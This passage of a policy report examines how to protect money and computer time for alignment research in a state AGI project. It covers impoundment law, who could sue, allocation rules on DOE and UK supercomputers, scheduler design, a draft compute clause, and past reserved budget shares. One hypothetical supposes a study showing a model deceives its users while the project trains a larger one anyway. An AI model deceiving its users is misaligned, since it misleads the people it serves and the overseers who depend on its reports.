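| August | It signs $50M more and cancels $10M of July's grants; OMB releases the last $150M on the 31st | $70M |
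| September | It signs another $60M; on the 25th the president proposes canceling the rest | $130M |
| October 1 | $170M expires | $130M |

Congress caused the first delay, which was legal. OMB could defend the conditions it set in February as ordinary supervision of a new program, and GAO would have trouble proving otherwise by June. NIST's spending plan for 2026 was also still under review in June. The August cancellations might be illegal, but they account for only $10 million.

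By the time the president sends his message, the project has five days left to commit $170 million. A court ruling that only declared the message illegal would save very little of the money, because the project couldn't review enough proposals in that time. The researchers would also need the court to extend the deadline, and they would have to ask before October 1. Under a 1994 appeals court ruling, *City of Houston v. HUD*, a court can preserve money if the suit begins before the money expires, but it generally can't restore the money afterwards.

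The best time to intervene is much earlier. In this example, the project had committed nothing by the end of June, nine months into the fiscal year. Congress would see that if it required separate quarterly reports on the safety money. It could also require OMB to release the full amount, without conditions, within 30 days of the act, which would let the project open a call for all $300 million in April.

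### Money that lasts longer

If the money were available for two years, the project would still have the $170 million on October 1. The president could withhold it for 45 days after his message, until about November 9, and the project would then have more than ten months to award it. A president can't propose the same money for rescission twice, so one determined to cancel it would do better to wait until the second September.

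A longer deadline gave officials more time to delay housing counseling grants. The housing department published its call for applications for the fiscal 2025 grants on March 26, 2026, almost six months after that fiscal year ended, according to the National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The department expected to fund about 175 organizations. Five days before the final deadline, the administration proposed canceling $56.1 million of the $57.5 million for the grants.

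Officials cannot use a pocket rescission to cancel money that never expires, but they can still delay spending it. Deferring it beyond the end of a fiscal year would require a new message to Congress that states a lawful reason. A safety program might keep all its money and still fund no one for three years. For alignment research, that could be nearly as bad as a cancellation, because the results would come too late to affect how developers built the next systems.

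Congress could better protect two-year money by requiring the project to commit at least half of it by the end of the first year. It could also extend the final deadline by one day for every day that officials withheld the money. The extension would remove most of the benefit of stalling, but a court or a cooperative OMB would still have to enforce it. Congress could create a stronger incentive to release the safety money by blocking spending on capabilities until that happens, because a president who withheld the safety money would then delay the rest of the project too.

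### Who could sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs both standing (a concrete injury that the court can remedy) and a law that permits the suit. The Supreme Court's 2025 order concerned the second requirement. Foreign-aid groups had lost money, but the Court thought the 1974 law probably barred them from suing to enforce the appropriation.

If the Court eventually adopts that view, GAO may be the only one able to sue over a withheld safety appropriation. GAO must wait 25 days before suing under the 1974 law, which is a serious problem in the last month of the fiscal year. If the message were sent on September 25, GAO couldn't sue until late October. The executive would probably also challenge GAO's right to sue, since GAO is part of the legislative branch and the Court has already restricted its role in carrying out the law. So there might be nobody able to bring the question before a judge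 in time.

If private suits remain possible, researchers with signed grants have the clearest injury, though they may have to seek money in the Court of Federal Claims. Applicants are in a weaker position because they can't show they would have received a grant. A university with a strong record of federal grants might persuade a judge that it had lost a real opportunity, and so might a state that runs such a university. Scientists working on a government project would be in the worst position, because a judge would probably treat a shortage of research money as a management decision. A member of the public who feared an unsafe AI would lack standing, because courts don't accept an injury that everyone shares.

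Individual members of Congress generally can't sue over spending either, under *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), but a whole chamber might be able to. In the border wall dispute, an appeals court allowed the House to sue, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the case became moot.

Delay can also end a case before the courts decide whether the withholding was legal. A court issued an order against the administration's broad January 2025 freeze on grants and loans, but an appeals court threw it out because OMB had long since withdrawn the memo behind the freeze (Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*). The next plaintiffs to challenge a freeze have to start again. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), in the Washington University Law Review, notes that appropriations law is often exempt from judicial review.

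The foreign-policy part of the 2025 order could also matter to domestic research. If the safety money belonged to a project in a race with China, the government would surely argue that national security depended on letting the president decide how to run it. If the project were secret, a lawsuit would be harder still, since the government could refuse to produce the evidence.

### Why a small program is an easy target

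The 2026 cancellation took $810 million from 11 accounts, an average of about $74 million each. None was large by federal standards, and the education grantees were disputing less than $25 million. Withholding amounts this small hardly affects the federal deficit, but it also creates few opponents.

CAISI's $10 million mostly pays for testing inside the government, so no university would lose a grant if the money expired. A $300 million grant program would have more defenders. If it made 60 awards, as Britain's Alignment Project does, perhaps 40 congressional districts would have a recipient, whereas NIH has recipients in nearly all of them. Many of the new program's recipients would depend on other federal grants and might hesitate to sue the government over this one. AI companies have lawyers and lobbyists, but they also want contracts and lenient rules from the same administration.

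Having constituents isn't enough to protect a program's money. The administration canceled funding for housing counselors even though they work all over the country. They benefited from their organizations having lawyers ready to file within four days. A new alignment program could prepare for this by writing its awards early and making some of them to large universities or state institutions, which can afford to litigate. The drawback is that the best alignment work may be in small nonprofits.

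Full compliance with the Impoundment Control Act would ensure only that the money is spent. GAO can check whether a project committed $300 million by September 30, but it can't judge whether the experiments were worth running. A director could sign a $170 million contract on the last day of the fiscal year with a company that had never studied alignment, without violating the Act. A president who blocked that contract to save the money could be breaking the law, even if most alignment researchers agreed with him.

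## Reserving time on government computers

Once a government has bought a computer, the laws on moving and withholding money have little effect on who gets to use it. A state AGI project could spend its whole safety budget on schedule and still leave its safety team waiting for chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was.

Unspent money can usually be saved for later, but the hours when a chip sits idle are lost. A manager therefore has a good reason to give a slow-starting team's chips to somebody else. GPU-hours also aren't interchangeable like dollars, since old chips are slower and may lack the memory for the newest models. Large experiments need many chips at once. A team can save for a year to pay for a $10 million contract, but it can't run an experiment that needs 2,000 chips for one hour by using one chip for 2,000 hours.

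### Whether budget law protects machine time

The Impoundment Control Act no longer applies once an agency has spent the money on a supercomputer. The machine is then government property, as the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee tells its users. If the director of a state AGI project later gave the safety team's chips to a capability team, no appropriation would go unspent and no money would move between accounts, so GAO would probably have nothing to rule on.

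The time can still be worth as much as a large grant. INCITE is the main program for time on the Energy Department's largest computers. Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026), in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, put its average award at several million dollars.

Congress keeps some control through running costs. Electricity, repairs and staff need new money every year, and an appropriations act could attach a condition to it:

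> None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to operate the Project's computers for capability research in any quarter that follows one in which safety research received less than 25 percent of their processing time.

GAO treats spending that breaks a ban like this as a violation of the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending more than Congress has provided and requires them to report violations to Congress. The condition would make failing to honor the compute share a violation of budget law again. The ban has to cover only capability research, because a ban on running the machine at all would also stop the safety team. Congress would have to renew the condition every year or put the share in a permanent law.

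The existing permanent law on these computers is much looser. It requires the Energy Department to give researchers access "on a competitive, merit-reviewed basis" (GovInfo), and the department sets the percentages.

### How the Energy Department divides its leadership computers

The department's "leadership" computers for open science include Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. The department divides time on these computers among three programs and measures it in node-hours. A node is one unit of the machine, and each of Frontier's 9,856 nodes has four AI chips.

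| Program | Share of allocable hours | Who decides | Time on Frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INCITE | Up to 60% | The computing centers' leaders, after outside peer review | 37M node-hours in 2026 |
| ALCC (ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge) | 10–30% | Energy Department officials, after outside peer review | About 20M from July 2026 to June 2027 |
| Directors' discretion | Up to 10% | The directors of the two centers | Up to about 6M a year |

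No program in the table is for safety research. An alignment team would compete with people who simulate supernovas and fusion reactors. Berrill and colleagues report that applicants to INCITE for 2026 asked for about 2.2 times the Frontier time the program awarded. Reviewers judged 88 percent of the proposals worthy, but fewer than half of the new ones got time.

INCITE also favors work that can't run anywhere else. Many safety experiments consist of thousands of small tests on a model, and reviewers could reasonably send these to a smaller computer. Other experiments would break the centers' rules. The centers ban classified information and information about developing biological or chemical weapons from their machines, so a team couldn't use Frontier to study a classified model, and might be unable to test whether a public one gives useful weapons advice.

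INCITE's share of the Department of Energy's leadership computers has shrunk. The program began in 2004 with 10 percent of the science office's high-end computing, and the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Procedure for Leadership Computing Systems* set out a plan to give it at least 80 percent of the leadership machines. In 2009 the department replaced that minimum with a range of 60 to 85 percent, according to Helland (2009), in *ASCR Facility Allocation Policy*. The current rule is "up to" 60 percent. The 2009 change had a respectable purpose, as a review committee wanted part of the time to go to the department's own large projects. But the department made these reductions by changing its own policy, and a share reserved for safety research could shrink in the same way if it rested on agency policy.

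A smaller reservation inside INCITE has done better. Since 2022 the program has committed 10 percent of its time to researchers who are within ten years of their PhD and haven't led an INCITE project before. In 2026 they received 19 percent of its time on Frontier and 13 percent on Aurora, although INCITE encouraged reviewers to judge every proposal on merit alone. Applicants can't qualify for this reservation by relabeling their work, as they could with a safety share, because eligibility depends on when they finished their PhD and whether they have led an INCITE project.

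Both programs take back time that projects leave unused. The ALCC rules for the current year appear in DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*:

- On November 1, a project that has used less than 10 percent of its time loses a quarter of the rest. One that has used 10 to 25 percent loses 15 percent of the rest.
- On March 1, a project below 25 percent loses half of the rest, and one between 25 and 50 percent loses a quarter.

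Suppose a new safety team gets 1 million node-hours in July and spends the autumn hiring. By November it has used 50,000, so it loses 237,500. By March it has used 100,000 in total and loses another 331,250. The two cuts take 57 percent of its award, though it can ask for an exemption. At Argonne, the INCITE cuts come in May and September and are discussed with the researchers. The largest cut, 75 percent of the unused time, applies to a project that has used less than 10 percent of its award by September. The *Pullback Policy* of Argonne's computing center, ALCF, gives the full scale.

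Such rules penalize projects that start slowly, but the problem they address is common. At the department's third large computing center, in Berkeley, only 27 percent of projects were on pace in April 2024 to use at least 90 percent of their time on AI chips, while 7 percent had already used that much (NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*). For a safety share, it matters who gets the recovered hours. ALCC returns them to its own pool for other ALCC projects, so the program keeps the time that a slow project loses. A safety share could likewise give the hours to the next safety team in line.

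### Research computers for AI in the United States and Britain

The National AI Research Resource is a pilot program of the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department that gives US researchers access to AI computing, combining time on public computers with resources donated by companies. ALCF's *Allocation Programs and Awards* lists it as one way to get time on Argonne's computers. When the pilot opened in January 2024, its first call was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, a topic broad enough to cover privacy as well as interpretability. Safety researchers could therefore apply before researchers in other fields, but the call didn't reserve them a share of later rounds.

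Britain has gone further in its plans. In July 2025 ministers promised Parliament that they would spend up to £2 billion on public computing, including an expansion of the AI Research Resource. A new system for allocating the Resource's time would include "dedicated access" for the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. A slide from the STFC's *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024) had already listed AISI, under its earlier name, among the bodies with access to the Isambard computers in Bristol.

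Dedicated access could mean 50 chips or 1,000. Isambard-AI, the largest of the Bristol machines, has 5,448 AI chips, so a quarter of it would be 1,362. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, welcomed the plan but wanted more detail on how the new system would work.

The limits on what other users can get are much clearer. The last column of the table shows each limit as the number of chips it would keep busy for the whole project.

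| Route onto the UK machines | GPU-hours per project | Equivalent in chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway, for first-time users and tests | Up to 10,000 in 3 months | About 5 |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium companies | Up to 20,000 in 3 months | About 9 |
| AI open access | 50,000 to 1.4M in 6 or 12 months | 6 to 160 over a year |
| Sovereign AI companies | Up to 1M | 114, if spread over a year |

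The first three limits come from Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* (UKRI is the government's research funding agency), and the last comes from the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. An academic alignment team would have difficulty because of its topic, since the *AI open access call* offered time for AI in materials science, fusion, medicine, biology, quantum technology and research itself. A team wanting to study deception in language models would have had to present its work as one of these topics or settle for the equivalent of five chips for three months.

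### What the scheduler can do

A scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to chips and controls when they run. Its settings determine how useful a share is from day to day.

A quota caps the hours a project can use over a year, as INCITE's awards do, or over a shorter period. On one Swedish cluster, for example, the jobs a project has running at any moment can't total more than its monthly allocation of GPU-hours (NSC's *Scheduling policy and limits*). A quota doesn't give a project's jobs priority in the queue, so they may never start, and a team can reach December with 5 million hours unused.

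Argonne decides which jobs run first by looking at whether the project has time left, how many nodes the job needs, which program the project belongs to and how long the job will take, according to ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*. Larger jobs rank higher, and most weeks begin with a "Big Run Day" that moves the very large ones up. A project that has used up its time can usually keep running at low priority, in the gaps between other jobs. For the first 11 months of the project's year, though, jobs that need at least a fifth of the machine stay in the regular queues until the project has used 125 percent of its award. Since program type already counts in the ranking, an agency could raise the priority of safety jobs, or later lower it, by changing a setting.

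A dedicated partition sets chips aside for one group, permanently or for a fixed time. In October 2025, Argonne reserved 8,200 of Aurora's nodes, about three quarters of the machine, for 12 hours a day over five days (ALCF, *Recurring 8200 Node Reservation on Aurora Next Week*, 2025). That is 492,000 node-hours, more than half of an average INCITE award on Aurora. At Oak Ridge, users who want a reservation or higher priority apply to a council that meets weekly. In a state AGI project, the safety team would want a seat on the equivalent council.

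Preemption stops a running job to make room for a more important one. The University of Texas has used it on its Frontera supercomputer, where jobs in a "flex" queue run uninterrupted for an hour and can then lose their nodes to other users. The university charges 20 percent less for these jobs (TACC's *Running Jobs*). Preemption largely solves the problem of idle reserved chips, because capability teams can borrow them and the safety team can take them back within the hour. Borrowers have to save their work often to avoid losing much of it.

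### A quarter of 10,000 chips

Suppose a government cluster has 10,000 identical chips that run all year, and the law reserves 25 percent for safety research. The project could provide this share in two ways that look the same in a budget table. It could give the safety team a dedicated block of 2,500 chips, which comes to 21.9 million GPU-hours a year, or a yearly quota of 21.9 million GPU-hours at low priority.

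| Experiment | GPU-hours | Dedicated block | Low-priority quota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 short tests, each on 8 chips for 12 hours | 960,000 | Yes, in 16 days | Yes, in the gaps between other jobs |
| Retraining a model on 2,000 chips for 30 days | 1.44M | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Urgent test before a release, on 500 chips for 2 days | 24,000 | Yes, by pausing other safety work | Only if enough chips happen to be free |
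| Studying a training run at full scale, on 8,000 chips for 3 days | 576,000 | No | No |

The safety team can use far less time than its quota allows. If capability jobs keep 90 percent of the chips busy, an average of 1,000 are free, so the safety team can use at most 8.8 million of its 21.9 million hours, which is 10 percent of the machine's total. If capability jobs fill 95 percent of the machine, the team's share drops to 5 percent even though its quota hasn't changed. The free chips also come in small groups for short periods, which suits the short tests but not the retraining.

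The last experiment uses under 3 percent of the safety team's yearly hours, yet neither arrangement allows it. The team could run the same amount of computation on the block's 2,500 chips in just under ten days, which would be enough for many purposes, but not for studying what goes wrong when 8,000 chips train a model together.

A block wastes compute when the work is uneven. A new team that can use only 1,000 chips for the first six months leaves 1,500 idle and loses 6.6 million chip-hours, or 30 percent of its annual allocation. With a quota at *high* priority, it could use 1,000 chips until July and 4,000 for the rest of the year without losing any hours. The capability teams would dislike this arrangement most, since they couldn't predict when they would lose another 1,500 chips.

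A mixture of reserved chips and priority quota seems best. The safety team might have a block of 1,500 chips, which others can borrow until the team wants them back, and a high-priority quota of 8.8 million chip-hours for everything else. The quota could include the right to four full-scale runs a year, which would use 8,000 chips for a total of 12 days, or about a quarter of the quota.

Full-scale runs also waste some computing time, because chips sit idle while the scheduler waits for enough of them to come free. If ordinary jobs last 24 hours and start at random times, the last of the 8,000 chips comes free after a day, and the average chip waits 12 hours. That wastes 96,000 GPU-hours, a sixth of what the run uses, unless very short jobs can fill the gaps. Scheduling several large runs back to back, as Argonne tries to do each week, spreads this loss across them.

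### What a compute clause must state

The cluster in the example is simpler than a real one, where chips break down, new models arrive and managers reorganize the machine. A clause that dealt with the main problems might read:

> Each quarter, the Project shall make available for safety research, as defined in section 3, at least 25 percent of the working time of each type of chip it uses. Three fifths of that time shall be on chips assigned to safety research. Other jobs may borrow these chips but shall release them within one hour. For the other two fifths, safety research shall have priority over all other jobs. This time shall include up to four runs a year on 80 percent of the chips. Safety researchers shall have access to every model within seven days after other Project staff first use it. The Project shall make up any shortfall within two quarters, on its newest chips.

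The reserved share is a percentage of "working time". The Energy Department applies its shares to allocable hours, which are only part of the year. If 37 million node-hours are 60 percent of Frontier's allocable time, that time is about 62 million node-hours, or 71 percent of all the node-hours in the year. Repairs and the gaps between jobs probably explain most of the difference. A 25 percent safety share of allocable time would be 18 percent of the machine's total time. Excluding some hours is fair, since nobody can use a broken chip, but a manager shouldn't be able to exclude them at will. Argonne's October reservation was for debugging the system "and some large-scale runs". If debugging didn't count as working time, a project could classify a good deal of capability research as debugging.

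Applying the share to each type of chip stops the project from filling the safety team's 25 percent with hours on its oldest machine. INCITE already allocates time on each computer separately, and researchers can't exchange Aurora hours for Frontier hours. The rule also protects the share when a machine retires. Argonne's older Polaris computer is no longer available to INCITE for 2027, and a safety program with all its time there would have had to start again.

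Access to the newest models has no parallel in the older programs, because physicists bring their own software. A safety team with 2,500 excellent chips but only last year's model can't study problems that are new in this year's. The seven-day deadline is a guess. A project worried about theft would want more time, and could let the safety team use the model in a secure room instead of giving it a copy. But if the clause sets no deadline, the project could cite security to delay access, and outsiders couldn't easily challenge that.

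Unused compute hours can't be stored, so carrying them over means promising the safety team hours later. This should apply when the project withheld the chips, not when the team had nothing ready to run. Otherwise the team could build up a claim so large that nobody would honor it. The two-quarter deadline is needed because a debt in GPU-hours, like OpenAI's pledge, becomes a smaller share of total compute as the cluster grows.

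The project would also have to report more than total hours each quarter. It should give the hours used on each type of chip, how long safety jobs waited compared with others, the largest safety job that ran, and how often the project took chips back early. If safety jobs waited nine days and capability jobs two hours, Congress would know something was wrong even if the safety share was exactly 25 percent.

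### Computers that companies own

A state AGI project might own few of the chips it uses. The Energy Department is working with industry to expand computing for the Genesis Mission, according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). IBM has promised the national laboratories $50 million in access to quantum computers that IBM will continue to operate (StorageReview's *IBM Genesis Mission Award Pairs $50M in Quantum Access*). If a project rented AI chips in the same way, the contract would have to specify the share reserved for safety.

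When the government buys time on a company's chips, the base from which the safety share is calculated needs more care. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and sells the government 40 percent of their time. A quarter of the government's part is 10,000 chips, while a quarter of everything is 25,000. The company would agree to the smaller share much more readily, but it could then do the capability research on its own 60 percent and sell the result to the project. A contract for the smaller share should at least include in the base any chips that the company uses to build models for the government. It also has to give safety researchers the right to examine those models, which are the company's property unless the contract provides otherwise.

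The agency's contracting officer would enforce the term. Congress and the safety researchers wouldn't be parties to the contract, so they generally couldn't sue over a breach, and an agency in a hurry could agree to drop the term in return for more capability work. Congress can prevent that by requiring the term by law and forbidding the agency to waive it. To give the company a financial reason to comply, the agency could pay for the safety hours separately, and only after the company had delivered them on the right chips. But a company that values the contract at billions of dollars might accept losing the payment for a few million GPU-hours, so the penalty for a breach should probably be larger than the payment.

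Renting has one advantage for a safety team, which is that the team can hold money instead of reserved hours and buy computer time when an experiment is ready. Budget law protects the money until then. The team would need a guaranteed price and number of chips, because a shortage would otherwise leave it with money and nothing to buy. Agencies generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't yet appropriated, so guarantees for later years would depend on later budgets.

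Contractors run many of the government's own computers. UT-Battelle, for example, operates Oak Ridge's machines for the Energy Department. Even on a government-owned cluster, the people who set the scheduler's priorities might work for a contractor. In that case, the safety share would have to be in the contract as well as in the law.

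## What happened to earlier reserved shares of research and health budgets

No government has tried clauses like these on an AI project, but several have reserved parts of research and health budgets for other purposes. Three percentage shares and one fund in the United States, and two ring-fenced budgets in Britain, have run long enough to compare. The Human Genome Project's ethics program most resembles a safety share, because it used part of the project's budget to study the harm that the project might do.

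### Five percent of the genome budget for ethics

The Human Genome Project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Insurers and employers could have used the results to turn away people with genes that raised their risk of disease, and American states had once forcibly sterilized people in the name of eugenics. In October 1988 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the project's first director at NIH, told a press conference that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society. *Adapt or perish?* describes the announcement as sudden and unexpected.

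*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that NIH's genome center gave 3 percent of its budget to such research, known as ELSI, and raised the share to 5 percent in 1991. It also reports that the Energy Department, the other main American funder, gave a steady 3 percent after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing.

In 1993 Congress wrote NIH's share into law. *42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute* requires the director of what is now the National Human Genome Research Institute to make "not less than 5 percent" of its appropriation available for research on ethical and legal issues. The rule doesn't apply in a year when the director certifies to two congressional committees that too few proposals meet the review requirements. The director can then spend the money on genome science, which creates a temptation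 to certify. A safety clause could use a similar exception but carry the money over to the next year, which would remove that temptation.

The program's budget grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $23 million in 2021. Dolan and colleagues calculate that it received between 5.1 and 5.4 percent of the institute's budget for outside research each year from 2018 to 2021, but the statute appears to apply the 5 percent to the whole appropriation. The outside research budget was $437 million in 2021, so if the institute spent more than $23 million on its own laboratories and staff, as it almost certainly did, its total exceeded $460 million and the program received less than 5 percent. Ethics studies inside the institute's other projects might make up some of the difference.

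The Energy Department eventually closed its ethics program, while NIH's has lasted more than 30 years. The two shares began at about the same time and served the same project, but the 1993 law covered only NIH. This is probably the best evidence from these cases that a statute helps a reserved share last, but it isn't conclusive, because the department's program was smaller and at one point had only one staff member.

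The law protected the program's money better than its influence. In the early years, a working group of outside experts directed the two agencies' ethics programs, ran task forces on privacy and insurance, and drafted policy options. In early 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioral genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the group, resigned and accused the genome center of interfering with the group's budget and statements. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy".

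Collins and his counterpart at the Energy Department then commissioned an outside review, which found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group's policy work had ended. The panels that replaced it mostly reviewed grants and suggested research priorities. The 5 percent share continued throughout.

Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have used the review to get rid of a group whose agenda he disliked, or that the review may have moved policy work to committees better placed to do it, including one that advised the health secretary on genetic testing. They add that few of the successor bodies were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

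Critics had doubted from the start that the program could affect policy, although *We have never been ELSI researchers* notes that one of the program's original goals was to "develop policy options". In 1992 a House committee recommended paying for a separate advisory commission out of the ethics grants. The institute's own advisers wrote in 2005 that a grant program inside the government was "statutorily not capable" of making effective policy recommendations on the full range of problems. According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher objected that the program did too little to steer the genome research and, as part of the project, couldn't criticize it independently.

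Watson may not have wanted the program to do more. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of it, "It kept us from being attacked." Andrews reported a harsher remark, that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had fallen out with the project by the time she published the remark, but it is consistent with the first.

The defenders' best example is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how health insurers and employers can use genetic information. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to that law and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics, a company that had patented human genes. They also credit it with better consent forms and with NIH's rules on sharing genetic data. Two of the three work at a center that the program funds, and it is hard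 to know whether Congress would have passed the 2008 law anyway. They argue more modestly, and more convincingly, that policymakers had almost no research on the social effects of a new technology before 1990, and that the program paid for that research and trained the people who do it. They think it would be a mistake to require every such program to affect policy directly, and would rather have agencies outside NIH make the policy.

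Alignment research differs from ELSI research because it can produce methods that engineers use. But a project director could ignore those methods as easily as Collins could veto an anthology. An alignment team might receive its full 25 percent and publish a careful study showing that the current model deceives its users, and the project could still train a larger model the next month. A budget share can't prevent that, so the founding act would need a separate rule on which findings require the project to stop a training run or a release, and on who decides.

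Other countries copied the idea. The Dutch government earmarked 4 percent of a €189 million genomics program in 2001, and Norwegian programs in biotechnology and nanotechnology have set aside 2 to 5 percent. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* proposes reserving 5 percent for ethics work within research on deliberately cooling the climate, provided the ethics researchers are independent of the project.

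### The small business share

The US government reserves far more research money for small companies. Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR) in 1982. It now requires agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research to reserve 3.2 percent of that money for small companies. A second program requires agencies that spend at least $1 billion to reserve another 0.45 percent for joint projects between small companies and research institutions. The two programs awarded about $5.1 billion in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The SBIR share began at 0.2 percent, and Congress raised it in steps over more than three decades.

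Relabelling is harder here than with AI safety, because an official can check a company's size and ownership much more easily than an experiment's purpose. Agencies can more easily manipulate the outside research budget from which the share is calculated, so the law requires each agency to list the programs it leaves out of that budget and explain why. Even so, GAO found in 2013 that eight of the eleven participating agencies had not consistently spent the required amount between 2006 and 2011. An agency could also meet part of the share by moving existing contracts with small companies into the program.

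Josh Lerner's *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (1999) found that companies that won awards grew faster over a decade than similar companies, but only in places where venture capitalists were already active. Companies that won many awards did no better than those that won one. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared Energy Department applicants ranked just above and just below the cutoff. A first award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, while the much larger second-stage awards had little effect. Small early grants seem to have been the best use of the money, but reserving a percentage of the budget doesn't by itself encourage them, because the agency has to spend the whole amount.

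By 2025 the program and its smaller companion had invested more than $81 billion in over 34,000 companies, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). This large constituency, with members in every state, didn't prevent the program's authorization from expiring on September 30, 2025, while Congress was arguing over changes to it, including how to keep foreign governments from benefiting. Zhang (2026) reported in *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization* that agencies stopped asking for proposals and making the yearly awards. BioCentury's *Congress revives SBIR funding, creates new large award* (2026) calls the lapse the first sustained interruption in the program's history.

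President Trump signed a new authorization on April 13, 2026, after a lapse of more than six months. It adds stricter security checks, makes agencies limit how many proposals a company can submit, and expires in September 2031. The expiry date gives Congress a reason to review the program, but it also lets a few members hold up the money until they get the changes they want. If a safety share had an expiry date and the rest of the project didn't, capability research could continue through a lapse while the safety program stalled. Drafters who want a review could give the share and the rest of the project the same expiry date, or keep the old share in force until Congress passes a new one.

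### Ten percent for AIDS research

In the early 1990s, when most people with AIDS died soon after diagnosis, NIH and Congress agreed that about 10 percent of NIH's budget would go to research on the disease (Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*). By 2015 this came to $3 billion a year. Congress repeated the percentage in the guidance that accompanied each year's budget, and NIH complied, although no statute set it.

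AIDS research's fixed share of the NIH budget had strong defenders among patients and researchers. A separate office, the NIH Office of AIDS Research, was also legally required to write a plan for all of NIH's work on the disease, according to its *FY 2015 Trans-NIH Plan for HIV-Related Research*. Advocates credit the research with new treatments and methods of prevention. The treatments made the fixed share harder to defend, because AIDS was killing far fewer Americans while heart disease and Alzheimer's killed more. Critics wanted NIH's spending to reflect how much suffering each disease causes, as the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *What does a disease deserve?* (2015) explains.

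Congress left the instruction out of its 2014 guidance. Collins, by then the director of NIH, told his advisers that no other disease had a fixed share and that the case for keeping the AIDS share was "not a defensible one", according to an article on the website of KNUST, a Ghanaian university. On December 11, 2015, NIH announced it would stop reserving the 10 percent. It also planned to redirect $65 million of that year's AIDS grants toward ending the epidemic (KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*).

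The redirected grants suggest that the definition of AIDS research had become loose. NIH ranked research not directly related to HIV near the bottom of its new priorities, and its AIDS office reviewed grants due for renewal to see which fit. A fixed share of a growing budget probably encouraged scientists to relabel work on immunity or cancer as AIDS research.

In fiscal 2020 NIH still spent about $3 billion on AIDS research, but the agency's total budget had grown to more than $41 billion, so the share had fallen to about 7 percent. Keeping it at 10 percent would have provided about $1 billion more, though NIH may well have made better use of that money elsewhere. People could make the same argument against a reserved share for alignment research if alignment ever looks nearly solved, and the people running the project would probably reach that view before anyone else did.

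### A permanent fund that Congress kept cutting

The Prevention and Public Health Fund had the strongest legal basis of the American cases. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave it permanent annual funding so that its supporters wouldn't have to win a new appropriation each year. The law provided $500 million for 2010, rising to $2 billion a year from 2015.

The fund has never received $2 billion in a single year. Congress amended it five times, usually to offset the cost of something else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024). The original law scheduled $23 billion for 2010 through 2023. After the amendments and automatic budget cuts, health agencies received $12.3 billion, just over half. One of the laws that cut the fund, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, funded medical research. The fund was an easy source of savings because it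 had money scheduled for every future year and cutting it closed no program immediately.

The health secretary also had broad discretion over the money until 2014. In 2013 the department spent $454 million, nearly half of that year's total, on helping people enroll in the new health insurance markets. It argued, correctly, that insured people get more preventive care, but both supporters and opponents of the fund objected. Since 2014 Congress has decided which programs get the money and banned further transfers, and the list of programs has stayed fairly stable. This ended the secretary's discretion, but Congress could still reduce the total.

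A founding act could give an AGI project's safety program permanent funding in the same way, which would avoid the late budgets and slow releases that threaten a yearly appropriation. A later Congress could still take the money away. The funding would be somewhat more secure if it were a percentage of the whole project's funding, because nobody could then cut the safety program's share alone without publicly changing the percentage.

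### How a British ring-fence works

In Britain, ministers agree departments' budgets in a spending review every few years, and Parliament votes the money in broad totals. A Treasury ring-fence is a condition that stops a department from moving part of its budget elsewhere without the Treasury's consent. The government can change or drop the condition without passing a law, and researchers who lose money generally have no statute to enforce in court. An American clause such as the genome institute's 5 percent stays in force until Congress repeals or overrides it.

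The British arrangement avoids most disputes over impoundment because a government that controls Parliament can set a lower budget and has little need to withhold money secretly. A British ring-fence protects money well from a department's other needs, but for the same reason it offers very little protection from the government as a whole.

The UK coalition government that took office in 2010 ring-fenced £4.6 billion a year for science until 2015, while cutting most other spending. In a ministerial statement, the government promised to protect the sum "in cash terms", so inflation reduced what it could buy (Parallel Parliament, *Science and research funding 2011-12 to 2014-15*, 2010). By March 2015 scientists had lost over £1 billion compared with a budget that kept up with prices, according to the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE, 2015), which lobbies for research funding.

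The government had also changed what "science budget" meant. The old definition included capital, meaning buildings and large equipment, while the new one left capital out and added universities' research grants and the space agency. CaSE's *Spending Review 2010* (2011) argues that ministers couldn't have announced a freeze under the old definition, because they were planning to cut research capital by nearly 46 percent over four years. Much of that capital was ordinary laboratory equipment and maintenance. An AI safety budget that covered salaries but not chips would similarly leave out equipment that researchers need.

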